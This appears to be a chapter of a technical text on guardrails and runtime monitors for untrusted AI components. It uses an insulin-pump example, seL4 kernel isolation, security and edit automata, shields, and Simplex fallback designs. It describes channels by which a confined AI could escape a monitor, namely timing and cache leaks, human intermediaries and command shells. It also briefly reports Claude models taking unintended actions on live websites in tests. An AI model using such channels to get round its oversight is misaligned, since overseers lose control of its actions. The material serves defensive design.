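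This isn't enough with Martin's injector. After the injection in step 3, the AI can send the injector a 0 for step 4 before the new reading exists. When the reading comes in at 8, the monitor cuts off the AI, but the injector already has the 0 and delivers it. The next meal takes the reading to 9, as before.

The switch is better placed in the injector. In the design below, the monitor signals to the injector whose dose to accept, using two new events outside the AI's interface. The design also uses FDR's timeout operator, `[>`, which offers the events of one process but may change to another process at any moment.

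```
WATCHING = tock -> measure?g ->
             if g == 9 then alert -> STOP
             else if g == 8 then from_alg -> signal_alg!g -> OVERRIDDEN
             else (signal_ai!g -> from_ai -> WATCHING) [> (from_ai -> WATCHING)

OVERRIDDEN = tock -> measure?g ->
               if g == 9 then alert -> STOP
               else from_alg -> signal_alg!g -> OVERRIDDEN

INJECTOR = (from_ai -> ((inject_ai?x -> inject!x -> INJECTOR)
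                        [> (inject!0 -> INJECTOR)))
           [] (from_alg -> inject_alg?x -> inject!x -> INJECTOR)
```

The monitor and the injector have to synchronise on *from_ai* and *from_alg*. The patient and the algorithmic doser are unchanged, and CHAOS replaces the AI.

We can check the design by hand. At the start of each step, the injector is empty because it accepts a dose only after the monitor has selected a source, and the patient must receive that dose before the next *tock*. The algorithmic doser is idle for the same reason. If the reading is 7 or lower, the injection takes place whether or not the AI responds, because one timeout covers an AI that refuses the reading and the other covers an AI that sends no dose. If the reading is 8, the injector accepts a dose only from the algorithmic doser, which gives one unit. So at every step, glucose is again at most 8, and at exactly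 8 there is insulin in the body, as the earlier induction requires. The reading never reaches 9, and the system never deadlocks.

An AI can still answer an old request late, the next time the injector accepts input from it. This doesn't break the rule, because the proof doesn't depend on any dose given at a reading of 7 or lower.

A default dose of 1 would be just as acceptable as far as high glucose is concerned, but if the AI stopped outputting doses, the patient would receive one unit at every step regardless of the reading, which could push glucose dangerously low. In a real device, it would make more sense for the algorithmic doser to supply the missing dose.

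CSP's timeout may switch to the default dose even when the AI is about to answer, and monotonicity depends on this. If the default dose were possible only when the AI stayed silent, removing behaviour from the AI could add behaviour to the system, and a check with the most permissive AI would no longer cover the others. Allowing the early switch also means that the proof holds for a timeout of any length, including one so short that the AI never gets to dose. The engineers still have to choose an actual timeout that ends before the next reading is due.

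### What confines a program to its interface

The repaired pump tolerates anything the AI does on its two channels, but it has no protection against an AI that overwrites the monitor's memory or sends commands directly to the pump's motor. If the AI and the monitor run on the same computer, the operating system has to prevent both. Its innermost part, the kernel, controls which programs can reach which memory and devices.

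The best-known verified kernel is seL4. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification describes and nothing more, and for some configurations the proof extends to the binary code that the processor runs. Further security proofs show that a program can't change data without authorisation (integrity), learn other programs' information without authorisation (confidentiality) or interfere with other programs' access to resources (availability). A designer needs these properties to run an untrusted AI beside a trusted monitor.

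These guarantees hold only if someone sets the system up correctly. Integrity, for instance, requires that isolated programs have no write access to each other. Some configurations include a verified program that sets up the system at startup from a description of who may access what. Other configurations have fewer proofs. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, a research group that works on the kernel, lists the version for multicore processors as work in progress.

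The assumptions behind the proofs are also public. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of code that run while the machine starts are all assumed to be correct. The proofs also assume the good behaviour of any device that accesses memory without going through the processor. Such a device could overwrite the kernel, so its driver needs a separate proof. Graphics processors, on which most large models run, normally access memory this way, so for an AI on such hardware the proofs rely on one of their weaker assumptions.

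The kernel's developers report no functional defects in the verified code since they completed the first proof in 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. Over the same period they found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. I take this as good evidence that the proofs remove the errors they address, and that an engineer should look for any that remain among the assumptions.

 

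A monitor on top of the kernel has to wait for messages from other programs, so it also relies on the kernel's "receive" call to behave as the reference manual describes. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody has yet proved this. The existing proofs show that the code matches a formal specification, but not that the specification has every property the manual leads programmers to expect. Sison found no operating system verification that covers calls that wait for another program to act, but reports that proofs for some such cases in seL4 are almost complete.

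### Timing, people and command shells

Some channels are missing from an interface because nobody thought of them as channels. Suppose an AI component reads confidential records, and a rule forbids it to pass any of their contents to an outside party who can see when its replies arrive. The AI could reply at once to send a 1 and after two seconds to send a 0. The traces used here record the order of events but not the time between them, so the two replies are identical in the model, and a proof of secrecy would not rule out this leak.

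Programs that share a processor can pass information to each other without exchanging messages. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. One program can push another's data out of the cache, and the second can detect this because its next access is slower. seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels like this one. Sison describes a remedy called time protection, in which the kernel divides the cache between programs where it can, and otherwise clears the shared state and waits a fixed time before switching from one program to another. Earlier tests showed that x86 and Arm processors lacked instructions to clear some of this state, so some channels couldn't be closed. A research processor developed with ETH Zürich now has the missing features, but the proof that seL4 enforces time protection on suitable hardware is unfinished.

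How much a leak through the cache matters depends on the rule. The leak itself breaks a rule about secrets, but it doesn't change an insulin dose unless a program or person that receives the leaked information can change the dose.

People can be channels as well. PEPPER only advised the patient, but if the patient usually follows its advice, that advice affects the dose. A model of the interface with a display event and no injection event would leave out this effect, and a proof that the AI never injects too much would be trivial. A cautious model leaves the patient's response unconstrained, so that any dose the patient can give may follow any recommendation. The proof must then rely on something that limits the dose regardless of who requests it, such as a cap in the pump. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that can only produce text, if its readers can transfer money or change a computer's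 settings.

A command shell, the program through which users type instructions to a computer, makes the interface almost unlimited, even though it adds only one kind of event to the model, "run this command". A command can delete files, open network connections, or write and start a new program, so the AI can do nearly everything the computer can do with the shell's permissions. Checking the text of each command is a weak defence because countless different commands have the same effect. If RUN stands in for the AI, a rule such as "never delete a customer record" fails as soon as the shell has permission to change the database.

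Designers can also misjudge what an AI can reach through an existing interface. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) states that Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on live websites during tests.

A designer can still prove something useful about an agent that needs a shell by treating the shell and everything it can start as part of the AI component. The interface is then the list of connections out of the isolated machine on which they run. If that machine has no connection to the customer database, the AI can't delete a record, whatever it types. If there is a connection, the guardrail has to sit on it, and the proof depends on the kernel or virtual machine to stop the AI from bypassing the guardrail.

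## What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Even a guardrail that the AI cannot bypass can't enforce every rule. The rules it can enforce depend on what its monitor can observe and how the monitor can respond.

### Monitors that watch and halt

The simplest monitor watches a program and halts it just before an action that would break the rule. Firewalls work this way, and so do most protection mechanisms in operating systems. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

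1. The monitor observes a single execution, so the rule must judge each execution by itself.
2. The program may stop at any moment, so the monitor can't count on later actions to make up for a bad start. If it rejects a trace, it must reject every continuation too.
3. If the monitor rejects an execution, it does so after finitely many actions.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

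Schneider describes these monitors as security automata, which have a set of states, some of them initial; a set of input symbols, which here are the program's actions; and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and action. If the function gives no next state for an action, the automaton rejects the action and the monitor halts the program.

Schneider's first example enforces the rule that a program sends no messages after it has read a file. It has two states, *unread* and *read*. In *unread*, a file read leads to *read* and any other action changes nothing. In *read*, every action except *send* is possible. Here is a run on ⟨send, fileread, fileread, send⟩:

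| State | Next action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *unread* | send | allowed, state stays *unread* |
| *unread* | fileread | allowed, state becomes *read* |
| *read* | fileread | allowed, state stays *read* |
| *read* | send | no transition, so the monitor halts the program |

The guard on the water tank is also a security automaton, with no transition for *fill* when its count is 2. It refuses the action and lets the AI try another, but Schneider notes that this option doesn't let monitors enforce any more rules. Schneider also warns that *send* has to cover every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. This is the same requirement as the interface premise.

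Suppose an AI component decides which patient a clinic sees next. A monitor cannot enforce the rule "the patient is eventually treated" by halting the AI. Like "the tank is eventually full", the rule is a liveness property, so no finite trace violates it and the monitor never has grounds to halt the AI. Halting it might also mean that nobody gets treated.

A monitor can't enforce the policy "no secret influences the output" either, but for a different reason. Suppose a program reads a secret bit and then outputs a bit. A program that copies the secret and one that always outputs 0 can both produce the trace ⟨secret 0, output 0⟩. They differ only when the secret is 1. A monitor observes only the trace that occurs, so when the secret is 0, it can't distinguish the two programs.

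Halting a program can even create a leak. If a program outputs a random bit, the output reveals nothing about a secret bit. But if a monitor halts the program before it outputs a bit that differs from the secret, every bit it outputs equals the secret. Replacing an AI with RUN has the same weakness. RUN allows every output after every secret, so its outputs reveal nothing, but an AI that outputs a copy of the secret still refines RUN. A check with RUN can therefore establish a safety property for every AI, but not secrecy.

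A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as a ban on all messages after a file read. This ban keeps the file's contents out of later messages, but it also blocks harmless ones. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) adds that a monitor can't police malicious intent, because intent depends on the model's reasoning and a monitor observes only the effects of that reasoning.

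### Monitors that suppress and insert actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions of its own. It can therefore hold actions back while the program continues as if they had taken place, then release them once the whole sequence is acceptable.

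Take the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, an example from Ray. It isn't a safety property, since a confirmation can always come later. An edit automaton can enforce it as follows:

| Program attempts | Monitor's response | Actions that have taken effect |
|---|---|---|
| pay | holds the payment | none |
| confirm | releases both actions | pay, confirm |
| pay | holds the payment | pay, confirm |

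If the second confirmation never comes, the second payment never happens. The actions that take effect always satisfy the rule, a property Ligatti and colleagues call soundness. A program that follows the rule has the same effects with the monitor as without it, a property they call transparency.

Edit automata can provably enforce every renewal property for which doing nothing is valid and a computer can decide whether a finite execution is valid. In a renewal property, an infinite execution is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are valid. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit.

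A program can obey the rule "every open file is eventually closed" even if some file is always open. For example, it might eventually close each file but always open another one first, so that after its first action, its files are never all closed at once. A monitor that holds this program's actions until all its files are closed would hold them forever.

The technique works only for actions that can wait. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email whose reply the program needs before it can continue. The monitor can't hold the email back and let the program continue as if it had been sent, because the reply must come from someone outside. Ray's gate for software agents must decide on each action before the next one, and Ray proves that no such gate can enforce the payment rule. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes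 with an agent that was about to confirm. For an agent whose actions take effect at once, the enforceable rules are again only safety properties. Designers can avoid this limit for some tools by having the agent prepare a draft or a database transaction that takes effect only when complete.

### Actions that a monitor can only observe

A monitor that can only halt the program also cannot enforce some safety properties. "No request waits longer than three seconds" is a safety property, since any violation can be detected after finitely many events. But halting the program just before the three seconds are up doesn't prevent the violation, because the monitor can't keep time from passing.

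In 2012 Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this limit into the theory. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, which it can't. Two of their rules show the difference:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the clock ticks, but it can prevent the next login, so it can enforce the rule.
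- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, unless the system stops first. The violation happens at a clock tick, so the monitor can't enforce the rule.

Basin and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for a rule to be enforceable. The main one is that actions the monitor can observe but not prevent must never turn a compliant trace into a violation. In addition, a computer must be able to decide whether a finite trace can still be part of a compliant execution, and the empty trace must be compliant. Designers can check enforceability automatically for rules written as finite automata, although the worst case takes a lot of computation (the problem is PSPACE-complete). No algorithm can decide enforceability for every rule written as a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with an unlimited stack for memory.

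The distinction also helps avoid a modelling mistake. Basin and colleagues point out that in CSP, the monitor process must always be ready to take part in only-observable events. Suppose someone models the tank's guard as a process that synchronises on *spill* but never offers it. FDR would confirm that the tank never spills, but only because the model lets the guard block *spill*, an event that the real guard can only observe.

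High glucose is a similar case. Meals and the rise in glucose that follows are only observable, so a monitor that can only halt the pump can't keep glucose below 9. It needs to be able to insert a dose before the meal that would cause the violation.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) draws on this literature for a practical test of rules for software agents. A rule is a strong candidate for enforcement at run time only if the monitor can observe the event before it happens, the rule is definite enough to decide whether the event breaks it, operators can tolerate the intervention, and reviewing the event afterward would be too late.

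### Computing when to intervene

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. A monitor can't prevent the fall once the car is too close to stop, so it has to make the car brake much earlier. The paper's method calculates when, and produces a shield, which is a monitor that a program computes from a safety property and a model of the environment. The paper adapts the shield from earlier work by Bloem and colleagues for use in reinforcement learning, where an AI learns by trial and error.

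The computation treats the system and its environment as opponents in a game. The system picks actions and tries to avoid bad states forever, while the environment responds in the most harmful way that the model allows. For example, suppose a robot has to move to a neighbouring cell of this grid at every step and must never enter the pit:

```
+-----+-----+-----+
|  A  |  B  |  C  |
+-----+-----+-----+
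|  D  |  E  | PIT |
+-----+-----+-----+
```

The way from A down to D is a steep drop, and the robot can't climb back up. Cell E is icy, so whichever way the robot tries to leave it, it may slide into the pit. The computation marks the pit and works backwards:

| Round | Newly marked | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | pit | it is the bad state |
| 1 | E | every move out of E may end in the pit |
| 2 | D | the only move leads to E |
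| 3 | none | A, B and C all have a move to an unmarked cell |

The unmarked cells A, B and C form the winning region. The shield blocks every move that might leave it: A to D, B to E and C to the pit. It blocks the move to D, even though D doesn't touch the pit, because nothing can guarantee the robot's safety from there.

In general, let $W_0$ be the set of states that are not bad, and let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of states that can follow when the system performs action $a$ in state $s$. Each round keeps the states with at least one action whose outcomes are all still unmarked:

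$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \exists a\;\; \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_k \,\}.$$

In a finite model the sets eventually stop shrinking, and the last one is the winning region $W$. In a state $s$ of $W$, the shield allows exactly the actions with $\mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W$. Every state in $W$ has such an action, and every allowed action leads back into $W$, so the system stays safe and always has an action available. The shield also interferes as little as possible, because any action it forbids could lead to a state from which the environment can force a violation.

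The result depends heavily on the available actions. If the robot could stand still, the computation would mark only the pit, since the robot could wait forever in D or E. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) calls a shield that always makes a software agent halt "safe and useless", though it passes the safety test. The paper's method starts from a permissive shield and forbids one action at a time, each time choosing the action whose removal adds the most safety for the least loss of autonomy.

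Alshiekh and colleagues work through a more realistic water tank, which holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Their shield doesn't let the AI open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres if nothing flows out, and the level must stay below 100. The game has only 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

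*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) covers rules that limit how fast a quantity changes. To enforce them, the game's states must record several past states of the environment as well as the present one.

The same computation works for Martin's insulin pump. The bad states are those with glucose at 9, and working backwards marks only one more state, glucose at 8 with no insulin. The remaining states are exactly those that satisfy the invariant from the earlier hand proof, so here the computation finds the invariant automatically.

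The shield would overrule the AI only when the reading is 8, the patient has no insulin left and the AI picks a dose of 0. Martin's monitor, by contrast, takes control permanently at the first reading of 8. To be this selective, the shield has to track how much insulin remains, which no sensor in the model measures. It can calculate the amount from past doses, meals and exercise, but only if the model of how the body uses insulin is right.

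Engineers can place a shield before the AI to give it a list of safe actions, or after the AI to replace its unsafe choices. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank. The shielded AIs performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and in most cases learned faster. In the driving task, the shielded AI never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing when training ended.

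### Shields for progress and for probabilities

A shielded robot could go back and forth between A and B forever. If it has to return to C from time to time to recharge, it needs a shield that also enforces liveness. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) describes one for AIs that choose their actions probabilistically. This shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero, as an ordinary shield would. It also counts how often the AI has skipped a move that would make progress, such as the one from B to C, and raises the probability of that move each time until the AI takes it.

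This doesn't contradict Schneider's theorem, which covers monitors that can only halt a program and have no information about what it might do next. This shield changes the AI's choices and relies on a map of all possible moves, but it doesn't need the probabilities of the outcomes.

An operator can adjust how strongly the shield pushes for progress while the system is running, and can add new rules or remove actions that a broken part has made impossible. On 383 random grids, Anand and colleagues compared the shield with a simpler method that adds random moves to the AI's behaviour. For a similar average reward, the shielded robots visited the required cells much more often. In a simulated moon landing, the AI had learned only to land safely somewhere, and the shield guided it onto the landing pad.

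Rules that tolerate a small probability of harm are harder to enforce. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield for such rules can always be both safe and as permissive as possible. Its counterexample is equivalent to a coin toss that sends an AI to one of two rooms, each with a harmful and a harmless action. The rule allows harm with probability at most 0.5. An AI that would do harm only in the left room satisfies the rule, but one that would do harm in both rooms doesn't. If the AI picks the harmful action in the left room, whether the shield should block it depends on what the AI would have done in the right room, which the shield can't observe.

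As with secrecy, the rule concerns several possible traces, and the shield observes only one. The shield can stay safe by deciding in advance to allow harm in the left room and never in the right, but it then blocks an AI that would do harm only in the right room, even though that AI also satisfies the rule. Many practical shields instead block any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and Heck and colleagues note that this does not guarantee any limit on the total risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AIs trained with such thresholds in a grid with lava still committed a few violations.

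### How well the AI has to behave

The reverse question is which AIs would keep the system safe without a guardrail. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, answer it by computing the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on the AI that guarantees safety. Let $M$ be the rest of the system, $P$ the safety property and $\Sigma$ the set of events through which the condition may constrain the AI. The weakest assumption $A$ is the process over $\Sigma$ such that, for every component $N$,

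$$M{\downarrow_\Sigma} \parallel N \models P \iff N \models A.$$

Here $M{\downarrow_\Sigma}$ is $M$ with all events outside $\Sigma$ hidden, and $\models$ means "satisfies". A check with RUN in the AI's place succeeds exactly when the weakest assumption rules out nothing. For Martin's pump without its guard, the weakest assumption on the AI doser is that it injects a unit whenever the reading is 8 and the patient has no insulin left.

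The algorithm has five steps:

1. Combine $M$ with an error state that it enters whenever it violates $P$, and hide the events outside $\Sigma$.
2. Mark as errors all states from which the system can reach the error state without any further action by the AI.
3. Merge the states that the same sequence of visible events can lead to. If any state in a merged group is an error, the whole group is.
4. Allow all sequences that $M$ can never perform, since they can do no harm.
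5. Delete the error state and every transition into it. What remains is $A$.

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied this to an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its AI component, a 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate how far the plane is from the centre line and the angle between the plane's heading and the line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

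The coarsest version of the model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right, and the heading into left, straight and right. At each step the controller goes straight, turns left or turns right. Seven combinations of position and heading can occur, and the published model gives these safe commands for each:

| True position | True heading | Safe commands |
|---|---|---|
| centre | straight | any |
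| centre | left | straight, right |
| centre | right | straight, left |
| left | straight | straight, right |
| left | left | right |
| right | straight | straight, left |
| right | right | left |

The network doesn't have to be accurate to be safe. When the plane is on the right and pointing right, three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, and any of those three is acceptable. The other six would make it steer the plane off the taxiway or turn too far. Requiring one of the three acceptable estimates is looser than requiring the correct position, and developers can test a network against such conditions one image at a time. The researchers report that their industrial partner uses these conditions to help work out what to require of the network.

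Proving that TaxiNet satisfies the weakest assumption is infeasible because the proof would need a mathematical model of the network, the camera and everything the camera might see. But the assumption is a small automaton, so it can run as a monitor. It follows the network's estimates and stops the system at the first one the assumption doesn't allow. The monitor for the coarsest model has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft together. When the distance from the centre line is divided into 101 intervals, the monitor has 301 states, compared with 92,709. Computing it takes 82 seconds on a laptop.

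### A monitor that cannot see the plane

A monitor that followed the table would need to know the plane's true position, but the plane has a neural network because it lacks this information. So Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a second assumption that uses only the network's estimates. They prove that removing events from $\Sigma$ can only make the assumption stricter, and in some systems no sequence of estimates guarantees safety.

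In the published taxiing model, the plane starts on the centre line, pointing straight. Each estimate determines a command, and each command determines the next position, so the monitor can calculate where the plane is. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven rows of the table. It uses the estimates only as inputs to the controller, not as evidence of the plane's position.

This works only if the plane moves exactly as the model describes. Suppose the controller is steering straight down the centre line when a gust pushes and turns the plane to the left. The monitor still records the plane as being in the centre, where every command is safe, so it would allow the controller to go straight again, and the plane would leave the taxiway.

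Adding the gust to the model makes the monitor safe but much stricter. After one step straight ahead, the plane may be in the centre pointing straight or on the left pointing left. Turning right is the only command that is safe in both cases. The plane is then either on the right pointing right, where it must turn left, or on the left pointing straight, where it must not turn left. No command is safe in both of these cases, so the monitor has to stop the plane. A monitor with a separate position sensor would have had a safe command in either case.

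The researchers also measured how often the monitor would intervene, using a probabilistic model of the network's errors built from 11,108 images. The analysis confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either rule. But the probability that the monitor has stopped the plane approaches 1 as the run gets longer. This probability rises much more slowly with a more accurate version of the network. If the model of the plane is right, a better network therefore lets the monitored plane taxi further before stopping but doesn't make it safer.

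## Taking over before it is too late

The monitor on the taxiing aircraft can always stop the plane. Where stopping isn't safe, as with an aircraft in flight or an insulin pump, a guardrail has to hand control to a fallback controller while the fallback can still prevent harm.

Before each action, a simple monitor would check only whether the action could make the next state unsafe, and take over if so. This is enough for Martin's insulin pump because a dose works by the next meal.

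Checking only whether the next state is safe also fails for the car heading for a cliff. At 100 km/h and 10 metres from the edge, the car is still about 7 metres away a tenth of a second later, so the next state is safe, but no brakes can prevent the fall. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) reject next-state checks in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* because physical systems have inertia and it may be too late to correct their course.

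The monitor has to check for recoverable states instead. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller, starting from there, keeps the system safe forever, whatever the environment does within its model. Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states. The monitor allows action $a$ in state $s$ only if every state that can follow is in $R$:

$$\mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq R.$$

As with a shield, a system that starts in this set stays there. But a shield's winning region may be larger than $R$, because it contains every state from which some controller could keep the system safe.

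### Larger meals and slower insulin

Martin's monitor takes over at a reading of 8, and either of two small changes to the patient defeats it. In the first, a meal without insulin raises glucose by 2 instead of 1, while one unit of insulin still covers a whole meal. If the patient eats at every step and the AI withholds insulin, the readings go from 5 to 7 to 9, and the monitor never receives an 8.

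Alternatively, suppose meals have their original size but each dose works one step late, so it can't cover the next meal, only the one after. The fallback controller gives a unit at 8, and the next meal takes glucose to 9 before the unit works. Taking over at 7 repairs both cases:

| Step | Larger meals, takeover at 8 | Larger meals, takeover at 7 | Late insulin, takeover at 8 | Late insulin, takeover at 7 |
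|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 7, takeover | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9, alert | 7 | 7 | 7, takeover |
| 4 | – | 7 | 8, takeover | 8 |
| 5 | – | 7 | 9, alert | 8 |

When insulin acts late, the patient is beyond recovery as soon as the AI gives a dose of 0 at a reading of 7, even though glucose won't reach 9 until two meals later. A next-state check would allow that dose because the next reading can't exceed 8.

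The required margin follows from a short calculation. Let $r$ be the largest rise in one step, $d$ the number of steps by which insulin is late, and $\theta$ the lowest reading at which the monitor takes over. The last reading before the takeover is at most $\theta - 1$, so the reading that triggers it is at most $\theta - 1 + r$. The fallback controller doses at once, but glucose can rise $d$ more times before the first dose works. From then on, one unit becomes available at every step, which is enough for one meal. The highest possible reading is therefore $\theta - 1 + r(1+d)$. To keep it below 9, the monitor needs

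$$\theta \le 9 - r(1+d).$$

The margin between the takeover threshold $\theta$ and the danger level is the largest rise per step multiplied by one plus the delay. This puts $\theta$ at 8 for Martin's original pump and at 7 for each variant. The monitor must also act at any reading of $\theta$ or above, whereas Martin's code tests for exactly 8. With larger meals, a test for exactly 7 would fail if the patient skipped the first meal, because the readings would be 4, 6, 8 and then 9, the top of the scale.

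If meals are larger and insulin is also late, the takeover has to happen at 5, which is where the patient starts. If the patient ate in the first step, the takeover would happen before the AI had given a dose.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, helped develop the general design, known as the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to upgrade control software while a system was running.

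Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* introduces the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast, complicated one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that a human could take the fast program's place.

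Control is harder because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. But it is enough to know that the simple controller can handle the state that follows. Simplex therefore has three parts: an unverified *advanced controller*, a verified *baseline controller* and a *decision module* that switches between them. In the insulin pump, these are the AI doser, the algorithmic doser and the monitor.

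Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. It has a sophisticated controller for normal flight and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

Engineers have to verify that faults in the complex controller can't corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one runs on time and works correctly despite the faults they assumed. But a controller that runs on time may still correct the system's course too late. Adhikary and Dey (2026) note in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers don't consider a real-time deadline for the correction.

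Finding the recoverable states is often the main obstacle. If the system's equations and limits are linear, engineers can compute a baseline controller and a switching rule together by solving a standard matrix problem. Mehmood and colleagues write that there is no direct method for nonlinear systems.

### Black-Box Simplex

Black-Box Simplex is an alternative that doesn't need a verified baseline controller. It stores a plan that the decision module has already checked, and replaces it only with another plan that passes the same check.

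The model of the controlled system, or plant, is a function

$$x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i, w_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the state at step $i$, $u_i$ is the command and $w_i$ is a disturbance from a known range. A plan is a finite list of commands, and the system repeats the last one forever. A plan is *permanently safe* from a state if following it keeps every later state within the safety limits for every possible disturbance. Each step has five parts:

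1. The advanced controller proposes a command $z$.
2. The baseline controller proposes a plan $t$ that begins with $z$.
3. The decision module runs its *update* function. If it can confirm that $t$ is permanently safe from the current state, $t$ replaces the stored plan $s$. Otherwise $s$ remains.
4. The decision module runs its *step* function, which sends the first command of the stored plan to the plant and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, it stays.
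5. The plant moves to its next state.

As an illustration, suppose Martin's pump used this design and the baseline controller always proposed the AI's dose followed by one unit at every later step. Here is a run in which the patient eats at every step:

| Reading | AI's dose | Proposed plan | Decision | Dose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0, then 1 forever | accept | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0, then 1 forever | accept | 0 |
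| 7 | 0 | 0, then 1 forever | accept | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0, then 1 forever | reject | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 forever | accept | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0, then 1 forever | reject | 1 |

At the first reading of 8, the proposed plan fails because the next meal could take glucose to 9. The stored plan from the previous step is "1 forever", so the patient gets one unit. The AI regains control one step later, when it proposes a dose that leads to a safe plan.

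The safety theorem guarantees that the system stays within its limits, whatever either controller outputs, if the system starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans.

The proof shows by induction that the stored plan is always permanently safe from the current state. This is true at the start. Each update either keeps the stored plan or replaces it with another permanently safe one. After the plan's first command runs, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state, because the definition of permanently safe covers every disturbance that could have led there. So this is true at every step, and since any state with a permanently safe plan is within the limits, the system always stays within them.

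Both controllers can therefore be wrong at the same time. The decision module stops waiting and uses the stored plan if the controllers fail to respond or if its own check takes too long. An error in the plant model or the decision module can invalidate the guarantee.

A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, about *transparency*. A command is recoverable if a permanently safe plan exists from every state it can lead to. The advanced controller stays in control at every step if three conditions hold: all its commands are recoverable, the baseline controller finds a permanently safe plan starting with the proposed command whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every permanently safe plan. Each proposed command then leads to an accepted plan, and the system performs that command first.

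The second theorem requires much more of the components. If the baseline controller fails to find a safe plan that exists, the system is still safe, but the advanced controller loses control unnecessarily.

### Robots and simulated fighter jets

Mehmood and colleagues tried the design on simulated robots that start at rest on a circle of radius 10 and must cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers plan ten steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, and the researchers made them unreliable by cutting the optimisation short. The decision module accepts a plan if the robots keep their distance throughout and finish on paths that don't cross. After the plan ends, the robots continue without accelerating, so they can't collide later.

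With seven robots, the baseline controller proposed an unsafe plan at step 11. The decision module rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots safe. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans, but all the robots still reached their targets and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

Uncertainty makes the check harder because the decision module must calculate all the positions each robot might reach. For seven robots, this took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. The possible positions spread out over time because a stored plan is a fixed list of commands that can't respond to new measurements. This inability to respond would be a serious drawback in an insulin pump that also had to prevent low glucose, because a fixed dose of one unit per step suits a patient who always eats but is too much for one who doesn't.

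In the second case study, groups of simulated F-16s fly towards the centre of a circle. Their baseline controller consists of neural networks that compress the advice of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The researchers adapted the networks from encounters between two aircraft to larger groups, and didn't verify the result. They compared the networks alone with Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart:

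| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The four-aircraft case shows the benefit of transparency. Both systems were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off course. With fifteen aircraft, the group flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

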